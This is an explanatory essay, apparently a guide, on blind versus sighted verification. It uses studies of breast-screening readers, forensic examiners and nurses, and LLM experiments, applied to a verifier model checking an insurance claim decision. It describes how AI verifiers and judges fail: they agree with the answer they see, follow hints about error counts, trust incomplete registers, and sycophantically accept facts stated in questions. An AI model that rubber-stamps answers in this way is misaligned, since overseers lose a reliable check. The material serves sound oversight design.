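The Dutch second reader's opinion only mattered when the first reader had cleared a woman, so the rise in recalls suggests that second readers who could see a "no recall" opinion had been following it. It is unclear why English readers showed no sign of doing this. Perhaps disagreeing was easier in England, where a recall by only one reader led to another look at the images rather than straight to the hospital. The Dutch groups may also have differed in other ways.

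The Dutch researchers later estimated the effect of arbitration by randomly assigning a third reader to decide, after the fact, which of the women the first two readers disagreed about should be recalled. With arbitration, blind reading would still have done better than sighted reading, catching 76% of cancers rather than 72.7% and recalling 2.2% of women rather than 2.3%. But the third reader would have dismissed some real cancers along with the false alarms. The third reader's decisions were made only for the study and did not affect patients' care, and the researchers did not directly test the difference between blind and sighted reading with arbitration.

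*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) gives a better idea of what a blind second reader contributes. It covers 99,013 Dutch screens, all read blind by two radiologists, again without arbitration. The first reader recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second reader added 612 recalls, of which 82 found cancer and 530 were false alarms.

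Adding a second blind reader produced about six false alarms for each extra cancer, compared with fewer than four per cancer for the first reader. The extra invasive cancers were also more often low-grade, and some might never have harmed the patient. Coolen and colleagues compared two blind readers with one reader, so their figures do not show how many of the 82 cancers a second reader would have found after seeing the first reader's result.

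The radiologists in this study could not see each other's opinions, but both could see whether the mammographer who took the images would have recalled the woman, so the mammographer's opinion could have influenced them both.

### Firearms examiners

When a bullet or cartridge case is found at a crime scene, a firearms examiner compares its marks with those from a suspect's gun, and a second examiner usually checks the conclusion. At the Houston Forensic Science Center, the second examiner can normally read the first one's notes and conclusions. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* describes how, for selected real cases and disguised test samples, the laboratory hides both until the second examination is complete.

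Erwin Mattijssen and colleagues compared blind and sighted review in real firearms cases in a 2020 field study. Examiners disagreed more often when they could not see a colleague's interpretation and proposed conclusion (Mattijssen, Kerkhoff and colleagues, 2023, *Interpol review of forensic firearm examination 2019–2022*). They disagreed on 42.3% of the proposed conclusions in blind review and 12.5% in sighted review, according to the North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services, which keeps a library of forensic research for defence lawyers.

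The odds of disagreement were therefore about five times as high under blinding (0.423/0.577 divided by 0.125/0.875). The effect is much larger than in breast screening, perhaps because the judgements are so different. A mammogram reader decides whether to recall a patient, while the firearms examiners were judging how strongly the marks supported a conclusion. The examiners' task leaves more room for two competent people to differ and for one to move towards the other's wording.

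Nobody knew the correct answer in these cases, so the 42.3% is not an error rate. Some of the extra disagreements may have exposed serious mistakes, and others may have been differences of degree that did not matter. An examiner who saw a colleague's conclusion and adopted it may have been persuaded by a sound observation. The study shows that the first conclusion influenced the second, but not how often that influence did harm.

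The odds that a proposed conclusion became the final one were also about 2.5 times as high when it came from a higher-status examiner as when it came from a lower-status one. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, add that blinding had a greater effect when the first examiner had the higher status, for example by being allowed to testify in court. They describe the study as the only empirical one on verification in firearms examination.

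Scurich and Albright argue that laboratories should abandon sighted verification altogether. Their main example is a 2023 proficiency test in which examiners compared samples from a known gun with four bullets fired from other guns. One bullet was easy to rule out because it came from a different type of firearm, but 19.2% of the answers on the other three were false matches.

One examiner who reported a false match said a colleague had verified it "independently, but not blinded" and had agreed without further discussion. Scurich and Albright call such a check "worse than ineffective" because it gives the impression that two people reached the conclusion separately. A court that hears about the second examiner may trust a false match more than if only the first had reported it.

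This is a good argument against presenting a sighted check as independent confirmation, but a weaker one for abolishing sighted checks. A single failed check does not show how many errors sighted checks catch, and sighted examiners in the field study still disagreed with one conclusion in eight. Scurich and Albright themselves call for research into whether blind verification works.

A colleague checking blind could also have made the same false match in the proficiency test. Nearly one in five answers on the three difficult bullets was a false match, and some participants had assumed that at least one bullet must match.

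### Missed fingerprint matches

Fingerprint researchers can create cases with known answers by taking two prints from the same finger or from different ones. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, used such pairs to estimate what a blind second examiner would catch. In the original test, 169 examiners each judged about 100 pairs. About seven months later, 72 of them each judged 25 of their pairs again, without being told the pairs were repeats.

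The most common serious error was a missed match, in which an examiner wrongly concluded that two prints came from different fingers. The 72 examiners made this error in 8.8% of their comparisons of matching prints. When they judged 226 of their missed matches again after a long delay, they repeated the error on 68, so checking their own work caught 69.9% of these errors. Ulery and colleagues estimated that a different examiner working blind would have contradicted 81% of missed matches.

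Ulery and colleagues estimate that checking every conclusion that two prints did not match would reduce missed matches from 8.8% to 2.7% if examiners rechecked their own work after a delay, and to 1.7% if someone else checked it blind. Part of the difference arises because some examiners missed many more matches than others, so a randomly chosen colleague was likely to be better than the examiner who had made the mistake.

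Their data also show that examiners who worked separately did not make independent errors, as Knight and Leveson had found with programmers. A second examiner would miss about 19% of the matches that the first had missed, but only 5.5% of those that the first had not missed.

False matches were much rarer. Five examiners made six of them, and none of the 21 to 29 other examiners who judged each of those pairs made the same mistake. This is encouraging for blind checks, although six errors are too few for a reliable estimate. The result also may not carry over to other kinds of evidence, since the rate of false matches was much higher in the 2023 firearms test.

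The 81% includes more than correct identifications, because an examiner could also contradict a missed match by answering that the comparison was inconclusive or that the print was too poor to use. When the original examiners looked at their 226 missed matches again, they correctly identified only 47, called 97 inconclusive and judged the print unusable in 14. A blind check would often raise doubts about the first answer, and someone else would then have to find the right one.

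In this study, Ulery and colleagues inferred the effect of a blind check by comparing answers that examiners had given separately. No examiner verified a colleague's conclusion, and there was no comparison group that saw the first examiner's answer. The estimate therefore shows that blind checks could catch most missed matches, but not how many more they would catch than sighted checks. The examiners also knew that they were taking a test, and the pairs were harder than the average pair from a fingerprint database search.

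### Nurses checking medicines

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. The check is primed if the first nurse gives the second any of the details in advance, as in ISMP's example with the insulin syringe.

In 2016, researchers observed how nurses checked medicines at a children's hospital in Sydney, following 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The hospital's policy required independent checks for most medicines, gave the reasons for them and included a flow chart of each nurse's role. A reviewer later looked for errors by comparing each dose with the patient's records, without knowing how the nurses had checked it.

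The policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses:

| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

The nurses almost always checked, but hardly ever independently. The second row covers any check with at least one primed step, so it includes nurses who mentioned a single detail as well as nurses who gave away everything. The researchers could not tell whether the amount of priming mattered.

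There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a complete double check and 71 per 100 without. These rates are high because the study counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, except in the timing of the dose. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds ratio was 0.89, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.21. The study therefore found no significant benefit from the required checks, but it does not rule out a moderate one.

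This result provides almost no evidence about independent checks. The researchers combined the 36 independent checks with the 3,296 primed ones, so the primed checks determined the result. Analysing the 36 separately would not have helped much. If 72% of doses contained an error and independent checks had no effect, chance alone could easily produce 21 to 31 errors in 36 doses. If independent checks reduced the true rate to 60%, the expected number would be about 22, which is within that range.

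The 36 doses were also not a random sample. Nurses may have checked independently when a drug seemed especially dangerous, or the nurses who followed the policy may have been the most careful ones. Either could make independent checks look better or worse than they are. Measuring the effect of independent checks would require many more of them, assigned at random.

Primed checks may still be useful when a nurse asks for one. The hospital did not require a double check for another 1,577 doses, but nurses chose to do one for 416 of them, and only seven of those checks were independent. There were 29 errors per 100 doses with a check and 37 without one (odds ratio 0.71, interval 0.54 to 0.95). Less experienced nurses were more likely to ask for a check, so they may have been asking when they were unsure. If so, the second nurse had a real question to answer, unlike in a routine check.

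Other studies of double checking leave the same gap. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to conclude that two people prevented more errors than one. Of the three good-quality studies, one linked double checking to fewer errors, one found no association and one measured only how often staff did the checks. Only three of the 13 studies reported whether and how they had distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

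The ISMP responded in PSQH that the review mainly showed a lack of good research, and continued to recommend independent checks for selected uses. A hospital may reasonably use independent checks for its most dangerous drugs because the argument for them is plausible, but there is not yet good evidence that they reduce harm to patients.

Where studies have found a benefit from double checking, it has been limited. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison with 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines after a double check and 2.98 after a single check, though the researchers who made the comparison doubted that the difference was clinically important. In a randomised simulation with planted errors, 7 of the 21 pairs of nurses who double-checked detected the errors, compared with 2 of the 22 pairs assigned to single checks.

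Some checks fail because the second person does very little. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioid drugs, participants completed a median of one of the seven items in the double check. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double check. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the nurses checked the step that contained the error but did not notice it.

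When nurses don't follow double-checking rules, the reasons are often practical. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and a lack of available colleagues all made nurses less likely to follow the rules. The review also warns that a record of a completed check does not show that the check was independent. In Sydney, each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

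Many of these obstacles disappear when the verifier is a language model, but the Sydney result is still a useful warning that a written policy requiring independent checks is not evidence that people follow it.

### From disagreement to better outcomes

Checkers who had not seen the first answer disagreed with it more often than checkers who had, in both fields where researchers compared the two. The difference was 5.6 percentage points for first readers' recalls in England and about 30 points in firearms cases. Together with the experiments on language models, this is good evidence that seeing an answer makes a checker more likely to agree with it.

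It is less certain that the extra disagreements lead to better decisions. Suppose that blinding adds *D* disagreements in cases with two possible answers, and that the first answer is wrong in a share *q* of them. Arbitration corrects a wrong first answer with probability *c* and overturns a correct one with probability *e*. The number of correct final decisions then changes by

*D*[*qc* − (1 − *q*)*e*].

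In English breast screening, *q* is probably high for the extra disagreements, because about 84% of the first readers' recalls in the blind group did not lead to a cancer diagnosis. Arbitration therefore has more false alarms to remove than correct recalls it could wrongly overturn. For the firearms cases, nobody knows *q*, and the influence of rank on the final conclusion is some reason to worry about *c* and *e*.

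Counting correct decisions is also not enough when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. In Coolen and colleagues' study, the second reader's 612 extra recalls were right 82 times and wrong 530 times. If every disagreement leads to a recall, the formula gives a net loss of 448 correct decisions. Coolen and colleagues still favour blind double reading because they consider finding 82 more cancers worth the additional false alarms.

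## What to give the verifier and what to keep from it

A disagreement between the two models is worth settling only if both had the evidence. If the verifier disagrees because someone left the policyholder's letter out of its file, a claims handler will waste time on the dispute and learn nothing about the primary model. Whoever prepares the file has to remove every trace of the primary model's answer and keep everything a person would need to decide the claim.

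### The file for the burst-pipe claim

The verifier should receive:

- the raw data, complete and in the order in which the documents arrived, including any amendments to the policy
- the same neutral question that the primary model had: pay or refuse?
- the decision rules that claims handlers follow, such as whether the day of departure counts as a day of absence
- the form of the answer: pay, refuse or unable to decide, with reasons and the page that supports each one

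Everything the primary model wrote stays out, and so does anything that people or software added because of it.

| What to keep out | How it could reveal "refuse" |
|---|---|
| The recommendation | It is the answer. |
| The reasoning | A count of 43 days, next to a 30-day limit, leaves only one conclusion. |
| The confidence score | If the primary model is usually surer about payments than refusals, a low score points to a refusal. |
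| Summaries, timelines and highlighting | A timeline that starts on 2 January and omits the return on 9 January contains the mistake. |
| Queue labels, file names and status fields | A folder called "refusals to check" gives the answer away before the verifier opens a document. |
| Later entries in the claim record | A draft rejection letter, or a payment estimate reduced to zero, shows what the insurer plans to do. |
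| Hints about the expected result | "Check whether we can really refuse this" tells the verifier what the first answer was. |

A neutral question can still reveal too much. "Was the house empty for more than 30 days in a row?" favours neither yes nor no, but it reveals that the claim depends on the exclusion and makes the verifier less likely to look for other problems, such as an unpaid premium.

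Building the verifier's file from the original material is safer than deleting giveaways from a finished memo, because a text's structure can reveal the same information after its labels are removed. In *Verification Behavior Across Five Qwen2.5-Instruct Checkpoints* (2026), two AI models rated answers without being told which instructions had produced them, but the answers' structure could still reveal the instructions.

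### Telling a model how many errors to expect

A hint can influence a verifier without mentioning the recommendation. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, six models looked for language errors in 123 short passages, each with three to seven known errors. One prompt gave a number two below the true count, and another gave one two above it. With the higher number, which was four more than the lower one, the four GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors, but the two Gemini models reported only 0.1 to 0.2 more. The Gemini models reported too few errors whatever the prompt, so they were not better proofreaders.

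Even telling the models the correct number of errors did little to help them find the right ones. In a follow-up with 83 passages, it raised the score for reporting the right number of errors by 0.22 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the score for making the right corrections by only 0.04. The models may simply have been following the prompt, which stated the number as a fact. Either way, an insurer that tells its verifier "this file contains one mistake" should expect it to report one even if the file has none.

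Telling the models that the text had errors, without saying how many, had a much smaller effect. It clearly raised the count for two of the six models, by about 0.6 errors each.

### Removing information or asking a model to ignore it

An insurer could leave the recommendation in the file and tell the verifier to ignore it. Such warnings had mixed results with earlier scores and labels, and experiments on other kinds of biasing information suggest why. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Each decision appeared in eight versions that differed only in the person's race and gender, and in a ninth that mentioned neither.

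In the ninth version, the model really did not know, so Christian and Mazor used its answer there as the baseline. They measured how far its answer under each instruction was from that baseline. The table gives the average distance in log-odds, where a difference of 1 means the odds of "yes" against "no" differ by a factor of about 2.7.

| What the prompt asked for | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
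| Only a decision | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Decide from a version without them, placed later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. The instructions did improve fairness somewhat by reducing the average advantage of some groups over others. But a model told to imagine not knowing something does not reproduce the decision it would have made without that information.

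Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for prompting a copy of themselves that had not seen the original conversation. When the models received an answer from a copy whose prompt omitted race and gender, their decisions were closer to the blind ones than under any instruction, and the group differences were no longer significant.

The models were less reliable at preparing the prompt for the copy. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used the tool in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in its prompts to the copy, but 33% of them still contained gendered pronouns, as did 78% of Qwen's. Some prompts left out the question, even though the copy could not read the earlier conversation. The insurer should therefore use ordinary software to assemble the file instead of asking the primary model to write a blind version.

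The copy's answer should also go straight into the comparison, because a model that knows the biasing fact can still use that fact to decide whether to accept the blind answer. In a second experiment, the models judged 60 disputes between the user and someone else after seeing the verdict of a copy that did not know which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 followed that verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it did not.

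These experiments used two older models and hid a person's identity, not another model's recommendation, so the size of the effect may differ for a verifier.

### Withholding the conclusion without withholding the evidence

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found that feedback from a "blind" judge can make a system's answers worse. Their judge saw the answer but not the material that the answer had to be consistent with. That is almost the opposite of a blind verifier, so the finding is not an argument against using one.

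In their main experiment, a model wrote answers, a judge criticised them, and the model revised them once. A program or an answer key then scored the result, except that a small language model helped to match some of the answers to factual questions. What the blind judge lacked depended on the task:

| | Following instructions | Factual questions | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the blind judge saw | The response | The question and the answer | The worked solution |
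| What it lacked | The instructions | The source text | The problem |
| Correct before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| After feedback from the blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| After feedback from a judge with the missing material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| After a bare request to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |

The damage was clearest in instruction following. The blind judge's feedback led the model to fix 90 requirements it had missed and break 331 it had met. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of those 331, and the rest were side effects of other edits.

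Kumar and colleagues also tested a more realistic case than a judge that sees only the response. They showed the judge the user's request but removed every requirement about format, length and wording, as if those were in a separate set of rules. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 points, compared with 12 points when the judge saw only the response. An insurer would create the same problem if it gave the verifier the claim file without the rules its claims handlers follow.

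The results for the other two tasks are weaker. On factual questions, the blind judge did about as much harm as a bare request to revise, and on arithmetic it may have had no effect. Feedback from a fully informed judge made little difference on these two tasks when the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it improved results on all three tasks when the judge was Claude Haiku 4.5.

A more capable judge did not make up for missing evidence. Kumar and colleagues had three judges check 1,100 claims with and without the source document. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it accepts. Guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

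The documents also have to be the right ones. In another test, judges with no source raised 12.4 false complaints per correct answer. The correct source reduced that to 7.5, but a source from a different question increased it to 20.9. Giving the verifier a page from another customer's file could therefore do more harm than leaving a page out.

Written rules help in a different way. When Kumar and colleagues varied the inputs separately, the source accounted for all of the improvement in errors found, while a list of requirements reduced false complaints the most. They drew this distinction after seeing the results, from 166 answers, so the finding needs repeating. It fits the burst-pipe claim, where the letter contains the dates and the rules prevent a needless dispute about how to count them.

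### When a reference record is wrong

An insurer might put material in the file that is neither raw data nor the primary model's work, such as a register of policy amendments. Suppose the file contains an amendment that raised the limit for an empty house from 30 days to 60, but the register omits it. A careful verifier should notice the amendment, but experiments suggest that the register could stop it from doing so.

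Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with internet technical standards, whose publisher records which documents have replaced others. They wrote answers that cited replaced documents and asked four models to check the answers. The models saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents, without any sentence that mentioned the replacement. They could also see a line from the record of replacements.

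With a correct record, the models caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 outdated documents as still in force. The table shows how many of these 24 the models caught.

| What the model saw | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The documents alone | 23 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
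| Plus a record line reading "in force" | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Plus "no replacement recorded" | 6 | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| Plus "in force", labelled as an unverified note | 18 | 24 | 17 | 2 |
| Plus "in force", with a warning that the record was incomplete | 22 | 23 | 17 | 5 |

All four models did much worse with the incomplete record than with no record, and they made no comment on most of the citations they missed. The statement "no replacement recorded" was true, but it did almost as much harm as the false one. A second random choice of deleted entries gave similar results.

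Labelling the record as unverified or incomplete let three of the models catch most of the errors that the record had caused them to miss, but it also brought back false alarms. The test included 48 correct citations of documents that a newer document had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged eight of these when it had only the documents, none when it also had the record, and eight when the record was labelled. With the label, it seems to have ignored the record rather than weighed it against the documents.

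Shah and colleagues also gave the models the option of reporting a conflict between the record and the documents. Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 citations, while the other models used it for three at most. This option is easy to add to a verifier's answer form, but it can't be the only protection.

These models could see the answer they were reviewing, and the test covered only one collection of documents. Still, a blind verifier could rely on a faulty register too, and if the primary model had used the same register, both would apply the 30-day limit. The insurer should give the verifier the amendments themselves, and either leave the register out or state truthfully who compiled it and what it may omit.

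A reference can also be accurate but measure something different. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers about a property of materials with a database and found 116 apparent errors. In 107 of them, the model had correctly given the value measured in experiments, while the database listed one calculated from theory. Similarly, one verifier might count nights away and another calendar days, so the decision rules need to define the count.

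### Chain-of-Verification and its successors

In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had a model draft an answer, write questions to test its facts, answer those questions and then revise the draft. In the "joint" version, the model wrote and answered the questions in one prompt that also contained the draft. In the "factored" version, it answered each question in a separate prompt, without the draft or the other answers.

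On short biographies written by Llama 65B, an automatic fact-checking score rose from 55.9 without checking to 60.8 with the joint version and 63.7 with the factored version, so hiding the draft added about three points. A further version that explicitly compared each new answer with the draft before revising reached 71.4, a larger gain than hiding the draft gave. The revised biographies were also shorter, with about 12 facts instead of 17.

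The wording of the questions mattered too. On a difficult task that asked for lists of names, 22% of the names were correct after the model answered open questions and 19% after it answered yes-or-no questions containing the claimed fact. In some examples with ChatGPT, Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that the model tended to agree with a fact stated in the question whether or not it was true. For the burst-pipe claim, "On which days was the house empty?" is a better question than "Was the house empty from 2 January?"

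Because the model writes its questions from the draft, they may not cover what the draft left out. Given the primary model's memo, it would write a question about when the family left but might not write one about whether they came back.

The original method also relied on what the model already knew. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a model without outside data may confirm its own wrong answer. Polat and colleagues tried Chain-of-Verification on newer models answering questions about chemistry and materials and found no improvement. Checking the answers against databases and supplying the correct value when a check failed reduced the share of wrong chemical formulas from 22% to 4%.

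*MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent method, combines separate questions with source documents. The same model plays three roles. The first writes an answer from a set of documents, the second turns the claims in that answer into questions, and the third answers the questions from the documents without seeing the first answer. Training penalized the model whenever any of the third role's answers differed from the matching claim in the first answer. The share of responses consistent with their sources rose from 55% to 75% on average across two benchmarks. This gain came from the whole training procedure, so it does not show how much hiding the first answer contributed.

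At least one successor shows the verifier the answer, which makes it a sighted check by the definitions used here. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes a team of AI agents in which the verifier sees another agent's specific claim and the evidence offered for it, but not how that agent reached its conclusion.

### Length, privacy and data the primary model collected

A verifier may overlook something in the original records because they are longer than a summary. When Kumar and colleagues mixed the correct source with up to ten irrelevant documents, the share of errors that judges found fell by 2 to 5 percentage points. When the task was summarising long documents, giving the judge the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700.

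A much shorter extract can work nearly as well as the whole source. Kumar and colleagues selected the three source sentences closest to each claim in the answer, about 11% of the text, and the judge found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source. But this method uses the first answer to choose the evidence. For the burst-pipe memo, it would select the sentence about leaving on 2 January and could easily omit the one about the return a week later. The verifier would then inherit the primary model's mistake, even though every sentence it received came from the letter.

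If the file is too long, the insurer should choose pages based on the question and the policy before the primary model answers. An omission at this stage would affect both models, so it is better to leave out whole documents that are clearly irrelevant than to pick sentences. Asking the judge to restate the source first lowered balanced accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665 in one test, so it is a poor alternative. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for every complaint worked better, reducing false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per correct answer while still catching almost as many errors.

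Raw data also contain more private information than a memo does. The burst-pipe file includes photographs of a family's home and a record of when they were away, and if the verifier comes from another company, a second company handles both. The insurer can run the verifier on its own systems, or use software to replace names and account numbers with consistent placeholders in the files for both models. The dates have to stay because the decision depends on them. The primary model should not choose what to remove, since it may delete a detail that it has wrongly classified as irrelevant.

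The hardest case is when the primary model collected the evidence itself, for instance by searching weather records or extracting dates from scanned letters. There may then be no complete file of evidence from before it started work. Even a list of its searches can show the verifier which answer the primary model was considering.

One approach is to attach the underlying material to every finding. In *Not All Evidence Is Admissible*, Zhang, Catalano and colleagues (2026) did this for medical AI systems that use other software to analyse images and find documents. A program that outlines part of the eye, for example, returns a precise-looking measurement even when its outline is wrong. Zhang and colleagues put each result on a "card" with the material behind it, such as the outline drawn over the original photograph. Without knowing which diagnosis the answering model favoured, a checker compared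 the cards with the original case and passed on only the cards it accepted.

Zhang and colleagues compared the checker with a random selection of the same number of cards, to test whether removing cards helped only because the answering model had less to read. The checker did significantly better on eye photographs, chest X-rays and written medical questions.

For an insurance claim, the equivalent is to give the verifier the scanned letter along with any date extracted from it, and the full search results rather than the passages the primary model chose. The verifier can then catch a misread date, but it can't discover a record the primary model never looked for.

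To check the search as well, the verifier has to collect its own evidence. *Solver Agent* (2026), a system for calculations in theoretical physics, gives its verifiers their own computational tools so they can rederive results without relying on the original calculation. An insurer could likewise let the verifier run its own searches, starting from the claim form and the policy. The insurer would then pay to collect evidence twice, and some disagreements would arise only because the two models had found different documents.

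## Solving the case afresh or reviewing the first answer

A verifier with the whole claim file can either work out its own recommendation or review the primary model's memo for faults. Only the first approach can be fully blind, because a reviewer has to see the memo. The two approaches also catch different mistakes.

### What each method can catch

| What is wrong with the memo | Fresh solution | Review |
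|---|---|---|
| It recommends refusing a claim that the insurer should pay | Returns "pay", so the answers differ | Catches the mistake if it finds the fault in the argument |
| It leaves out the family's return on 9 January | Uses the return in its own count, without having to notice that the memo omits it | Has to notice something that is not on the page |
| It cites a policy clause that does not exist | Never sees the citation | Can look the clause up |
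| It correctly recommends paying, but only because it counts 43 days and misreads the 30-day limit as 60 | Also returns "pay", so the answers match | Can compare the limit with the policy |

The last mistake doesn't harm this family, but the same misreading would lead the insurer to pay for a house that had stood empty for 45 days. Comparing the reasons would show that something is wrong, but someone would still have to read the memo to find out what.

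### Reviewing is not always easier

The usual argument for reviewing is that checking an answer takes less work than finding one. For example, finding the prime factors of a large number can be very hard, but multiplying them to check is easy. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples where this advantage disappears. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. The burst-pipe memo is more like the sum, because a reviewer has to read the letter and count to confirm the 43 days, which is most of the work of deciding the claim.

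Language models can even be worse at reviewing than at solving. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, reports that models were often less accurate at judging proposed solutions than at solving the same tasks, across multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems. This is surprising because guessing between "correct" and "incorrect" gets half of a balanced test right, while guessing among four options gets only a quarter right.

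The models accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, and they tended to miss small errors in otherwise correct solutions. The burst-pipe memo has one such error, a wrong start date in an otherwise sound argument.

Finding the step where an argument goes wrong is a separate skill. *Hard2Verify* (2026) tested 29 models on judging each step, or finding the first error, in models' answers to recent, open-ended maths problems. People had spent more than 500 hours annotating the steps of those answers. With a few exceptions, open models did worse than closed ones.

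### What makes a review succeed or fail

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems and review one another's solutions. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The problems comprised 2,347 in maths, 1,196 questions testing knowledge and 901 reasoning problems in ordinary language. Each reviewer saw a problem and a worked solution, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict. Zhou and colleagues measured two rates:

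- true positive rate = Pr(reviewer accepts | solution is correct)
- true negative rate = Pr(reviewer rejects | solution is wrong)

Reviewers accepted more of the correct solutions when the problem was easy, which raised the true positive rate, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong solutions they rejected. This seems to be because reviewers work out their own answer as they read and reject a correct solution that does not match it. In one example, GPT-4o reviewed a correct solution to a probability problem, wrongly calculated 1/5 itself and rejected the correct answer of 1/3. When GPT-4o rejected correct solutions to hard problems, 39.1% of its reviews contained this kind of mistake, according to a second model that classified them.

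The strength of the model that wrote the solution mainly affected the true negative rate, the share of wrong solutions that the reviewer rejected. On maths, Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3 32B. Weaker models more often contradicted themselves, made arithmetic mistakes or never stated a final answer. Stronger models tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it, which left few visible errors for a reviewer to notice.

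As the primary model improves, it makes fewer mistakes, but a reviewer catches a smaller share of them. A persuasive memo cannot mislead a verifier that never reads it, but the cases a strong primary model gets wrong may also be hard for the verifier to solve.

Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at reviewing solutions. On problems of medium difficulty, the relationship was nearly linear, with correlations above 0.9. On hard maths problems, balanced accuracy (the average of the rates at which a reviewer accepts correct solutions and rejects wrong ones) levelled off at around 0.65 however capable the reviewer was. On the easiest ones, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 32B both solved nearly everything, but their accuracy as reviewers differed by about 0.1. If a model can solve a case almost every time but reviews it less reliably, it is more useful as a solver than as a reviewer.

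Zhou and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the reviewer to solve the problem first and then judge the solution against its own. With this prompt, Qwen2.5 72B still accepted fewer correct solutions when the maths problems were hard, and rejected fewer wrong solutions when strong models had written them. The check is still not blind, because the reviewer can already see the solution when it starts solving.

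A blind solver can fail in a related way. Suppose a question has three options and is so hard that the verifier always chooses a wrong one. It will then disagree with every correct first answer. If the primary model is also wrong, and each model is equally likely to pick either wrong option, they will agree half the time. A reviewer that accepted or rejected answers on this basis would have a balanced accuracy of 0.25, worse than guessing. Zhou and colleagues use this mechanism to explain why some of their reviewers scored below 0.5 on hard reasoning problems. A blind check would do less damage, because disagreement leads to arbitration instead of automatic rejection of the first answer, but it would still waste time arbitrating correct answers and miss half the errors.

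Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025. The main patterns also appeared in a model with 235 billion parameters and in two models that reason at length before answering, though those two were better at rejecting wrong solutions when the problems were easier.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that reviews improve results more on logic and maths than on factual recall. A reviewer can retrace a calculation from what is on the page, but it can confirm a remembered fact only if it knows the fact or can look it up.

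Reviewing does use fewer tokens than solving afresh. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, GPT-4o used an average of 193 tokens to review a solution and 482 to write one. When GPT-4o filtered solutions from the much smaller Qwen3 4B, 95.4% of those it kept were correct, about the same as when GPT-4o solved the problems itself (95.2%). But Qwen3 4B was already right 93.8% of the time, so reviewing could improve accuracy only a little.

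### Hiding the conversation instead of the conclusion

Fresh-session review hides only the conversation that produced the work. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested it with Claude Opus 4.6, using 30 pieces of the model's own work with five planted errors each. Song compared four kinds of review, planning three runs of each:

- one review in the original conversation
- a second review in the original conversation, with the first review visible
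- a review in a fresh session that also saw the original request
- a review in a fresh session that saw only the finished work

A reviewer could find every planted error by objecting to every line, so Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the reported errors that are real, and recall is the share of the real errors that the reviewer reports:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

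F1 is high only when both are high. Song calculated it separately for each piece of work and then took the average.

| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, finished work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Original conversation, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
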